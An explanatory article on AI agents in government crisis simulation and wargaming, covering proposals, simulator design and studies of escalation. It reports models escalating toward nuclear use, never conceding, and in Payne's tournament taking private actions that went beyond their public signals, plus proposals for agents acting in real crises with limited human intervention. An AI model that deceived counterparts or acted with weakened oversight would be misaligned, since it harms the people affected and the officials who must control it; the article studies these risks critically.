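# AI agents in government: simulating crises, negotiating policy, and the problem of oversight

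## What the proposals are and the terms they use

Governments, armed forces and research institutes are experimenting with groups of AI programs that rehearse crises, argue over policy or stand in for the people a policy affects. Some governments also want such programs to carry out public business. The field combines the old practice of wargaming with recent software that can hold a conversation, and it takes its terms from both.

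Suppose a ministry has to prepare for a failure of the national power grid in winter. It needs to know what the grid operator would do in the first hours, how long the hospitals could run on generators, which factories would close without protest and which would demand an exemption, and whether the neighbouring state would go on exporting electricity. The ministry could have people from all four meet for a day, or it could have software play their roles.

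The software is a **language model**, an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. An **agent** is a language model with a goal or role, a memory, and a set of actions it can take over several steps. For example, an agent playing the grid operator can cut off a district in the first round and still have a record of that in the third. A **persona** is a written profile of the character an agent plays. The hospitals' persona might include how much diesel is in the tanks and which minister the director answers to. Personas change the output. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), agents played a lawyer and a data scientist in an exercise about information technology. The lawyer was more likely to mention legal compliance, and the data scientist was more likely to raise concerns about training data.

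The four agents form a **multi-agent system** when they share a setting in which they exchange messages or respond to each other's moves. An **adjudicator**, which may be a person, a set of rules or another language model, works out the consequences of each round's moves, such as what happens when the operator cuts off a district that the hospitals were counting on. The adjudicator then gives the players a new situation, and they move again.

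The whole exercise is a **wargame**, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and see the consequences. It need not involve a war. Peter Perla's 1990 definition, which the Naval Postgraduate School in California cites, does refer to warfare and opposing sides. But Hogan and Brennen also count disaster responses and technology problems, and under NATO's wargaming handbook a game needs only players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback on the results. Many people would call the blackout game a **crisis simulation** instead. Hogan and Brennen also point out that a game without human players is, strictly, only a simulated wargame, though they set the distinction aside. It may matter a little, because by their own account the main benefit of a human game is what the players learn, and a game without human players loses that benefit.

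Policy papers tend to use "agentic AI" for all of this. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI website, distinguishes "agentic AI" from "AI agent". An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a long period with minimal supervision. The four agents in the blackout game would hardly qualify as agentic AI under this definition, because they have no common objective to divide.

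### Simulating, advising and acting

The ministry can use its agents in three ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

**Simulating** produces a set of possible courses of events. The ministry runs the simulated blackout a hundred times and studies the results. ARENA, a crisis simulator from the Dutch think tank HCSS, is used this way. HCSS presents its findings as hypotheses for discussion and states on the *ARENA* page that it is not a forecasting tool. A mistake in a simulation can leave the ministry poorly prepared. If the agent playing the neighbouring state keeps exporting power in every run because its underlying model leans towards being helpful, the ministry may buy too little diesel. The error is easy to correct if somebody notices it. Otherwise, its effects will appear in a real blackout, perhaps years later, when few people will think to blame the simulation.

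In **advising**, the output is a recommendation, or at least a set of arguments meant to guide a choice. One clear example is KITA AI, a tool that United Nations University developed with AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria. According to United Nations University's *KITA AI* page, a user enters a policy problem, the system creates a council of agents for the groups concerned, the agents make proposals and cross-examine each other, and a human policymaker decides. The harm from a mistake depends on that policymaker. An official with ten minutes before a meeting may approve bad advice about generators that someone who knows the hospitals would reject.

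In **acting**, the agent's output binds someone, as when it disconnects a district, grants a permit, or commits the ministry to a price for imported power. A mistake immediately harms people who had no part in the exercise, and whether they can recover depends on whether anyone can reverse the act. Wrongly disconnecting a dialysis clinic is far more serious than wrongly refusing a parking permit. According to ORF Middle East, the United Arab Emirates has announced that it wants to move half of its government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Participants at a roundtable the institute held on the subject generally agreed that the move should start with "high-volume, low-risk" services such as licence renewals, and that people should remain central to decisions on immigration, welfare, health care, security screening and court cases.

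The boundaries are thin because the same software can serve in each role. Suppose the neighbouring state cuts its exports in 70 of the ministry's 100 runs. As a simulation result, that figure only describes the runs. If "so buy more diesel" is added, it becomes advice. If the figure is connected to a purchasing system that places an order whenever it passes 60, the agents are spending public money, although they have done nothing different. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes governments as a whole moving from tools that support decisions to systems that act.

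### Before language models

Professional wargaming goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, which trained staff officers with *Kriegsspiel*, a game with two teams and an umpire. In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built competing Cold War games. The mathematicians' division gave players a fixed list of moves with fixed consequences. The social scientists' division let players describe whatever they would do and had a moderator judge the outcome. Computers could run the mathematicians' kind of game, and by the 1980s RAND had a system in which human players could face artificial ones that followed hand-written expert rules. The social scientists' kind still needed a person to read a paragraph of prose and decide what would happen next.

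Civil planners had their own tool, agent-based models, in which thousands of simulated people follow simple rules and their combined behaviour produces a crowd or an epidemic. These models show how a population moves, but Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) object in *WhatIf* that most of them run offline and report totals. The tabletop exercises that emergency planners rely on, they add, allow discussion but give no feedback on how a large crowd would respond. As early as 1979, Brewer and Blair warned that computer simulations of crisis decisions may mislead policymakers because computers cannot capture the complexity of real crises, a warning cited in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024).

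Cicero, a program that researchers at Meta published in 2022, made language models look like plausible players. It played the board game Diplomacy at a human level by combining a language model with a separate component for strategic reasoning. Diplomacy players negotiate freely and then submit moves, but an army can only attack, support or hold, and the rulebook determines the result. Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's 2024 system, removed these limits and let language models write both the moves and the consequences.

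### Who proposes what

The most sweeping proposal is *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, was formerly Estonia's chief information officer. The paper covers ten areas of government, including crisis response and policy-making.

Ilves and colleagues say that in crises, ministries work in separate command structures, update their dashboards by hand and coordinate slowly, while attackers already use AI. They want governments to treat simulation as critical public infrastructure, with agents running stress tests continuously, and they compare this to what flight simulators did for aviation safety. The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because engineers can repeatedly check a flight simulator against a real aircraft, but nobody can repeatedly check a simulation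 of a neighbouring government in a blackout against how that government really behaves.

The same chapter also proposes that agents take the first steps when a real crisis begins, before people have time to react. They would raise the alert level, dispatch repair teams, answer calls for help and issue the first public statements. People would supervise these decisions instead of making them, an arrangement the white paper calls "human-on-the-loop". Its precedent is the automatic defence of websites against floods of junk traffic. But an evacuation order is harder to reverse than a website filter, which can readmit wrongly blocked traffic within minutes.

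The chapter on policy-making goes further, proposing that legislators set broad goals and agents adjust the specific rules and thresholds "with limited or no human intervention". A city might instruct its agent to find the lowest-cost way overall to bring particulate pollution below the level that harms health, and the agent would negotiate with private firms' agents in a continuous market for emissions. The safeguards listed in the white paper are a log of each agent's reasoning, a way for people to contest or override high-risk decisions, a legally responsible person or institution behind every agent, and published figures on errors and fairness.

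Little of this rests on experience, as Ilves and colleagues acknowledge. They write that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment, call their own view of the technology relatively optimistic, and leave AI safety, ethics and regulation out of the paper's scope. Two of the hardest problems appear only as questions at the ends of chapters: how to keep automated defences from escalating a crisis, and how to undo a self-adjusting rule that has gone wrong. A longer successor paper followed in October 2025, with more than twenty contributors, including a deputy prime minister of Ukraine. None of the working examples in ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*, a trade-press account of the successor, simulates a crisis or rewrites a regulation. The examples are an Estonian court portal that sorts documents, a Ukrainian digital assistant that contacts citizens,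 and banks' monitoring of transactions.

The University of Birmingham took a more cautious approach. On 1 July 2025, its Centre for AI in Government and its Institute for Data and AI held a one-day workshop for researchers, technologists and public officials. The university's *Agents Who Argue* explains that the organisers had in mind systems in which each agent represents a viewpoint, a stakeholder or a goal, and reasons, negotiates or debates with the others. The agents are meant to disagree, so that an official could see the arguments over a policy before they happen in the real world. Participants outlined AI companions for public service workers, simulations of future social scenarios, models of who influences whom in a political system, and a framework for judging when AI reasoning is appropriate in legal decisions. These were only ideas, and the organisers concluded that such systems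 need stress-testing in the setting where people would use them.

### The promised gains

The proposals give more figures for speed than for any other promised benefit. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland that works for the US military, said in *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* that its tools could cut the planning and running of a wargame from months to a few days. By then, it had demonstrated getting a new scenario running in under two weeks. Hogan and Brennen's software finished in less than a minute a tabletop exercise that takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more. In a planning exercise that Small Wars Journal describes, two groups of 16 officer-students with AI support played nine full turns between them in under three hours, or four or five each, while groups without it managed one or two. The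 article also equates the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones, because the software ran hundreds of random variations inside each turn. That comparison is harder to accept, because repeating a turn with different random outcomes adds no new decisions by the players.

Speed also matters in ordinary planning meetings. Emergency planners at an American university, who worked with Li and colleagues on a simulated evacuation of 12,278 people, wanted results during the meeting because the group would have left if it had to wait hours. Fast simulation of this kind gives people more time to think. *The Agentic State* describes a different use of speed, in which agents act first in a real emergency and leave people less time to think.

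The proposals also include replaying games. Human games are so laborious to design and judge that hardly anyone plays one twice. Staff at Johns Hopkins APL's new GenWar Lab told Army Times (*New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming*, 2025) that players would be able to rewind a turn, try another move and consult a log of how each decision was made. On its *Generative Wargaming* page, APL promises "dozens of alternative futures", and an APL section head has spoken of thousands of variations on a plan, compared with the three a commander's staff would consider now.

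Hogan and Brennen replayed a dispute between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three pairings of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, 4 times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. A single game could not have revealed that pattern. They rightly caution against trusting the raw probabilities, since repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not its biases.

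It is mainly the civil projects that promise more viewpoints. In *Before It Goes Public*, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, reports using AI personas to look for blind spots in official messages before release. *KITA AI* (2026), the research paper behind the United Nations University tool, objects to systems that deliver a single consensus, and treats a failure to agree as a result worth explaining to the policymaker. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that deliberate on behalf of individuals. Such agents could join far more discussions than a person has time for, including technical ones that would require training and ones that rely on information a government cannot readily share. The 746 people in the study preferred being represented this way to giving their input to a single AI model, but most would rather have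 taken part in person.

Lower cost is the vaguest of the four. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can make wargames cheaper to produce and easier to replicate. Hogan and Brennen's system runs on an ordinary gaming laptop, so computing need not be a major expense. Traditional games are expensive because experts write the scenario and judge the moves, and the large savings come from having a model do that work. Kevin Mather, who heads the GenWar Lab, does not expect a model to do it as well. He speaks of "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up human learning, and says AI will not replace traditional methods. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sees a danger in replacing the experts. When a language model both plays the actors and adjudicates, its output determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated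 world, with no expert to rule a move unrealistic.

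## How a crisis simulation with AI agents is built and run

The problem with letting one model both play the actors and judge their moves is easier to see by following a single turn step by step. In the blackout game, a turn starts with a written description of the hour, the temperature outside, which districts have power, and how much diesel the hospitals have. Each agent reads the part of this description that the designer lets it see, along with its persona and its memory of earlier rounds, and then produces a move.

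If s is the present state and a₁ to a₄ are the moves of the grid operator, the hospitals, the factories and the neighbouring country, the next state is s′ = T(s, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄). The transition function T is a mathematical description of the adjudicator's job. It may include chance, so the same state and moves can lead to different next states. The designer has to decide what s includes, how the agents choose their moves and what T is, and any of these decisions can skew the result before the simulation begins.

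### Scenario, persona and memory

The scenario determines which parties are represented by agents, and a party without an agent cannot act. The blackout game has no agent for the gas supplier, so gas keeps flowing in all hundred runs unless the adjudicator interrupts the supply.

Designers can take a scenario from history instead of inventing one. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes joint work on Snow Globe by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel has linked the system to a dataset of 496 historical crises. A historical crisis provides a realistic starting state, but the model's training data very likely includes how the crisis ended. An agent playing Kennedy in 1962 may therefore draw more on the historical record than on reasoning about the situation.

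A model used to simulate a live crisis can lack information about recent events. *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability* (Taylor, 2026) introduces a GPT-assisted negotiation game by describing the situation in mid-September 2026, when fighting continued and two American envoys had just visited Putin and Zelenskyy. A model whose training data end earlier has no record of those visits unless the briefing includes them. In a trial of Snow Globe with Mistral 7B, a small model whose training data ended in 2022, several players asked their AI assistants about current events, and some grew frustrated when the assistants could not help.

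The designer then writes the personas. For a game in April 2025, Brennan and colleagues offered players six kinds of assistant, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician, and these did behave differently. An earlier attempt to tailor an assistant to each player from a survey had produced assistants that behaved surprisingly alike. The underlying model can still override a persona. In testing, Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation when that was out of character, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. The ministry's choice of model therefore affects how stubborn the simulated neighbouring state can be.

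An agent's persona may include a goal. If the designer writes "protect your own supply, but avoid a breach with your neighbours" into it, a cooperative outcome is partly the designer's doing. Without a goal, the agent does whatever its training makes likely, and nobody can afterwards judge its moves against a stated goal.

What each agent can see matters as much as its goals. *Crisis-Bench* (2026) tests how an agent handles a company's public relations through a seven-day crisis, with 80 storylines across eight industries. The software keeps the private account of events strictly separate from the public one. Formally, the test is a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the agent has to act on an incomplete view of the situation. It is based on the idea that training a model to be helpful and honest makes it worse at withholding information. If that is right, the agent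 playing the neighbouring government may admit to a shortage sooner than a real government would, which would make the simulated winter go more smoothly than the real one.

Memory is another weak point, because a language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software has to store a record of the game and feed it back to the model, and in a long game it usually has to shorten that record. Suppose the grid operator promises the hospitals in round one that they will be the last to lose power, but the summary omits the promise. If the operator then cuts their power in round five, anyone reading the log would think it had betrayed them, when in fact the promise was missing from its memory.

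### From a move to its consequences

The simplest way to collect a player's move is to offer a menu of actions. Menus make moves easy to count across runs and give people and models the same options. But players can only take actions the designer thought of, and the mix of options biases the outcome. For example, if a menu has eight ways to retaliate and two ways to make concessions, an agent choosing at random will retaliate four times in five on average.

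Earlier game-playing AI depended on fixed moves because it learned by trial and error over huge numbers of games. Black and Darken (2024), who develop such systems for combat simulations, warn that success at games like chess or Go is hard to repeat in real wargames, which have more possible starting positions and more branches at every step. Agents that write their moves in free text don't have to choose from a fixed list, but the adjudicator then has to deal with the wider range of moves.

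The order in which agents move also affects the results. If the grid operator and the neighbouring state move simultaneously, each acts without seeing the other's move, and both may respond to the same shortage and overshoot. If they take turns, the second to move has more information and can look more skilled than it is.

The simulation then needs a way to decide the effects of the moves. One option is a rulebook, which might state that a power cut of a given length in given weather empties the hospitals' tanks in a set number of hours. Anyone can read this version of T before play starts and object to specific rules, but it doesn't cover moves its writers did not foresee. A human expert can rule on unforeseen moves and explain the rulings, but not for hundreds of games. A language model can rule on any move at any hour. However, its T is not written down, so the designer can learn it only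 from individual rulings.

Suppose the grid operator writes, "We ask heavy industry to reduce demand and are preparing further measures." The adjudicator first has to decide whether this is a polite request or a threat of compulsory cuts, and whether the factories have heard it yet. Then it has to decide the result, although nobody gave it a figure for how much power the factories can spare. So it writes that most of them comply by evening and free 400 megawatts, while an aluminium smelter refuses and its owner telephones the prime minister. The smelter wasn't in the simulation before, but in the next turn the agents read about it as a fact, and the hospitals count on the 400 megawatts. The text doesn't show which details the adjudicator inferred from the move and which it made up.

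Brennan and colleagues call such adjudication "hallucination with purpose" and count it as a benefit of language models, since an open-ended game needs outcomes that nobody planned. They have a point when the game is meant to exercise people's judgement, because officials can practise on an imaginary smelter as well as on a real one. Invented outcomes are less useful to a ministry that wants to know how much diesel to buy, because the number it gets has no source.

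A hybrid simulation, which combines a language model with physics-based software, leaves the language model less to invent. In Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim*, users type plans in ordinary language, and the system passes them to AFSIM, a military simulation framework that uses physics to work out the consequences, such as whether a missile reaches a ship. But the language model still interprets what users type, so if it misreads an order, AFSIM will produce physically sound results for the wrong plan. Physics also can't determine how the smelter's owner or the prime minister will respond.

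Finally, the software updates the state of the simulation and determines which agents learn of the outcome. The neighbouring government might hear about the smelter immediately, from the newspapers a day later, or never, and its next move may depend on which of these happens.

### ARENA and the ceasefire in Ukraine

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of wargames played by AI agents. ARENA, a simulator from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), is more recent and more elaborate. It gives each agent the character of a particular political leader, using a five-layer psychological profile that HCSS bases on ratings by political psychologists.

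Kommandeur, Barontini and Sweijs (2026), in *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself*, used it in October to study a ceasefire in Ukraine that breaks down. Their seven agents play the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and NATO. The ceasefire fails in one of four ways, and before the leaders have the situation under control, one of four outside shocks occurs, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or a cyberattack on Europe's power grid. Pairing each type of failure with each shock gives 16 scenarios, and the team ran each one ten times, for 160 runs.

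They draw three main conclusions. First, events during a crisis matter more than what set it off, because an unrelated emergency can change its course dramatically. They single out Taiwan as particularly dangerous. Second, the cohesion of the Western coalition is decisive, because in many runs Russia gains the advantage once Ukraine's supporters divide. Third, leaders respond differently to the same circumstances.

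The third of these was nearly built into the simulation. Political psychologists rated the leaders differently, the designers put those ratings into the profiles, and the agents then behaved differently. This is some evidence that the profiles work, which is useful given the trouble with Snow Globe's personas, but it adds little to what was known about the leaders.

The finding about outside shocks is more interesting, but the choice of roles limits it. No agent plays China, so the blockade has to be scripted, and the seven leaders have no Chinese counterpart who might answer an offer or back down. The 16 scenarios combine four triggers with four shocks, so as HCSS describes the design, there is no run in which the ceasefire fails without an outside shock. The runs can therefore only show how the effects of one shock differ from those of another.

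HCSS offers all this as hypotheses rather than forecasts, and "decisive" is a strong word for a hypothesis.

Ten replays are enough to show what usually happens in a scenario, but rare outcomes are much harder to measure. If Russia comes out ahead in nine of the ten, the result is unlikely to be chance. But if each run has a 5% chance of ending in the use of a nuclear weapon, the probability that none of ten runs does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. By the usual 95% standard, an event that never appears in ten runs could still have a true rate in the simulation as high as 26%, and one that appears once could have a rate anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 45%.

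The crossed design works better for broad comparisons. Each shock appears in 40 runs, ten with each trigger, so the claim that Taiwan is worse than a cyberattack can be based on 40 runs of each. If an event never occurs in any of the 160 runs, the ceiling on its rate falls to about 2%. But that figure is an average over 16 different crises, and a disaster specific to one of them could be more likely than that and still not appear in its ten runs. All these rates describe the simulated leaders, not the real ones.

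### People against an AI-run Russia

The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a single game with people on one side, almost the reverse of ARENA. In November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0, as Wolfe reports in *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by warships, in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO had to work out whether this was a business venture or a military encroachment.

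Both sides made their opening moves at the same time and then reacted to each other over five turns, while a gamemaster introduced new developments and intelligence. The AI had no allies to persuade, but the attachés had thirty minutes each turn to reach a majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although individual countries could still act alone. Wolfe says in one place that the whole crisis spanned roughly 24 hours and in another that each turn did. The difference is large when a player can announce an export ban, file a protest at the UN and stage media footage in a single move.

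The institute's prompt set rules for the model's decisions. It assigned weights to the institutions of the Russian state, with the highest for Putin's regime, and a penalty for escalation equal to the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Events could change the weights. For example, a NATO use of force added 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight.

The AI played the opponent quite well. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block it, protested to the Security Council, banned Arctic crude exports, released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to press on, while others wanted to hold back for fear of losing the public argument. The attachés and the outside experts on Russia recognised the mix of legal claims, economic pressure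 and deniability from real Russian conduct.

They also found the simulated Russia too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never attempted the personal back-channel pressure between heads of state that Russia has used in past crises, and never acted disproportionately. One expert described real Russian escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which was largely missing from the simulation. The simulated state also ran smoothly, whereas real Russian operations suffer from corruption, supply problems and bad news that gets distorted on its way up the hierarchy.

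Wolfe traces much of this to the design. The escalation penalty rewarded caution. The prompt named Putin's regime as the institution with the most weight but contained nothing about his appetite for risk or how he interprets insults, so it modelled "an institution rather than … a regime". The adjustments of 0.1 were too small to change the AI's behaviour noticeably, which may be why some players felt that the pressure continued whatever NATO did. Wolfe also suspects that the training of language models played a part, since it tends to produce reasoned, consensus-style answers. One game with one prompt is not enough to separate these causes. A second game without the penalty would have helped, as would a human team playing Russia for comparison. The model was also old by the end of 2026, so the effects of its training may not hold for its successors.

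Human participants also helped by catching a legal error. The AI had declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, citing the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that SOLAS provides for no such zone. The AI also offered Poland preferential terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy. A gamemaster was checking the AI's output for obvious errors, but only lightly. If agents had played every side and a language model had adjudicated, the game might have continued as if the zone were legal.

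The zone may not have been a mistake. Wolfe counts an invented legal framework among the AI's successes, because it forced the allies to debate how to answer a baseless but plausible-sounding claim, and a real government might well try the same bluff. The model's stated reasons did not show whether the zone was a mistake. The prompt asked for two or three sentences of rationale, and these mostly described what a move achieved, without giving the alternatives or why the model had rejected them. So the experts also could not tell what Russia ultimately wanted. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, apparently to have a diplomatic move on the list.

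Wolfe's main remedies are to state an objective from the start, record rejected options, and add a behavioural profile of the leader that includes triggers for disproportionate action. The profile makes the design more like ARENA and gives it the same problem. If the designers list humiliation as a trigger in the prompt, they should expect the simulated Russia to lash out when humiliated.

### Programmes in use and in development

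The US Air Force is building a larger system, WarMatrix, in which the language model does not decide the results of combat. It was first used operationally in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026 and had more than 150 participants. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), the participants played more than six moves of 24 hours each, physics-based models informed the adjudication, and human judgement remained central to it. The AI's role was to speed up the analysis around these older tools.

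The U.S. Air Force briefing *WarMatrix* says that a traditional wargame takes 12 to 18 months and that the system cuts development times by 70% to 80%. The first software release is due this winter and the second in spring 2027, with deployment on more secure networks to follow in 2027 and 2028. The roadmap also includes AI-generated courses of action and a mode in which a user plays against the AI, so the role of language models may grow. Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract* reports an $80 million award, announced on 14 August 2026, to Code Metal, which built the platform with the Air Force.

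Johns Hopkins APL's tools are at a similar stage. Its staff are adapting GenWar and a companion system, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, to run on classified networks with sensitive data about US adversaries, according to NextGen Defense. Army Times reports that agents will advise human players as staff or oppose them as enemy leaders. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) also plans an experimental programme, GenWar X, to create adversary personas. The problems of the Arctic exercise are likely to recur in that work.

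The CIA's work with Snow Globe is smaller and still at the research stage. The April 2025 game had six human players, each with an AI assistant, and they rated the experience 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Presumably not all six answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All who answered thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but this was an impression rather than a test of accuracy. Brennan and colleagues plan more complex games using declassified and synthetic intelligence data.

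China's armed forces started with a different kind of AI. Black and Darken describe Mozi, a training and education system that covers whole campaigns and keeps a human in the loop, and AlphaWar, which was inspired by DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program. Such systems learn to win inside a rule-bound simulation and do not need a language model.

None of these programmes does comparable work for civil emergency planning. Snow Globe's scenarios have covered geopolitics and AI incidents. The university evacuation that Li and colleagues simulated is closer to what the ministry in the blackout example would need, but it was a research collaboration on a single problem at campus scale. A national blackout would also involve ministers, companies and a foreign government, and planners would again have to write personas for them.

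## Why simulated crises escalate, and when they do not

Agents that simulate a crisis often escalate it. Researchers have reported this since early 2024 but disagree about the cause, and one set of games in 2026 went quite differently. The cause matters to the ministry in the blackout example. If the simulated neighbour cuts off its exports in most runs, that may reflect how real neighbours behave, what the language model learned in training, or a sentence in the prompt.

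### The first experiment

Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations, named after colours, over fourteen daily turns. In each run, one model played all eight. Each day a nation could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences. In the prompt, the team told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the team ran each scenario ten times per model.

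To compare runs, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. De-escalation scores −2, an ordinary diplomatic act 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. They added up the scores of each nation's actions to get its daily escalation score, then averaged this over the eight nations.

None of the five models significantly lowered the score over the two weeks in any scenario. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. Military capacity grew under every model, although they could choose to disarm. In some runs, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores rose by more than half in a single turn, and the team found no reliable way to predict when this would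 happen.

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its actions were far more violent, and about 7% of them were nuclear. One of its justifications ended "We have it! Let's use it." It also explained a round of peace talks by reciting the opening of *Star Wars*, so some of its behaviour was probably noise.

The average scores depend partly on how many actions a model takes, because each score is a sum. In the neutral scenario GPT-4 scored 9.8, more than twice Llama-2-Chat's 4.4, although GPT-4 committed no violence and Llama-2-Chat committed several violent acts per run. Llama-2-Chat submitted about a third as many actions. A government that keeps holding exercises can therefore outscore one that starts a war but takes few other actions. Most of the increases between the start and end of a run were also too small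 to be statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that no model calmed things down and that severe acts, though rare, came without warning.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

The best-known later experiment appeared in February 2026 and used newer models and a much more elaborate game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Across the games' 329 turns, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

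Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own forecasting skill. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. Each then saw the other's signal and action, and could decide how far to trust the next signal.

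The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven were forms of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The remaining ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the values from −95 to 1,000 that Payne used to score them.

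Payne also built in accidents. Any nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline between 12 and 20 turns away. The wins, excluding games that models played against themselves, were as follows:

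| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2's reversal came from escalating more when games had a deadline. Without one, it mostly promised restraint and kept its promises, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it was losing a race for mineral deposits on the last turn and accepted the risk of a nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

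When little was at stake, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, most of its actions went further than it had signaled.

The deadline may not fully explain the reversal, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. Games without a deadline were about wavering allies or a rising rival, while some games with a deadline described an enemy about to launch a first strike, or prison or execution for the leadership if it was defeated. Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. Each cell in the table is also based on four to eight games.

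No model made a concession in any turn of any game. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. The mildest move any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which models picked 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation.

The game's rules help explain this. The side that took the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won outright. Conceding to an opponent who did not also concede could therefore only lose ground. The victory conditions ignored deaths unless both sides were destroyed. The briefings also discouraged concessions by warning that allies would defect from a leader who backed down. Another rule discounted threats against cities until one side had used a smaller nuclear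 weapon, so players who wanted such threats to count had a reason to use one.

All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, by the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. Threats did little to prevent escalation, since opponents backed off after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

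Payne uses the tournament's most quoted figure, 95%, for two different counts: games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, and games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Each count is 20 of 21 games. In the game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

The figure for nuclear use is less informative than it looks. Payne counts any game in which a move reaches the rung for a limited strike or higher. Two of the higher rungs are threats or preparations, so a game could count without anyone detonating a weapon. Players also have many chances to cross the threshold in each game. Six of the 30 rungs are at or above it, so two players choosing rungs at random would reach it at least once in more than 99% of eleven-turn games. Games with a deadline lasted eleven turns on average.

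That level of escalation looks less common when counted by move rather than by game, because a single such move was enough to put a whole game in the count. An appendix lists 28 moves at that level that had a following turn. Even if the final move of every game were also at that level, the total would be about one in ten choices, half the rate of random play.

### A wargame that found ways out

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but did not see it at first. Their players led two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, through a militarised crisis over an old border dispute. The players wrote their moves in free text and set their own aims. Over several turns they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the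 demonstrations. The crisis went nuclear only after League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

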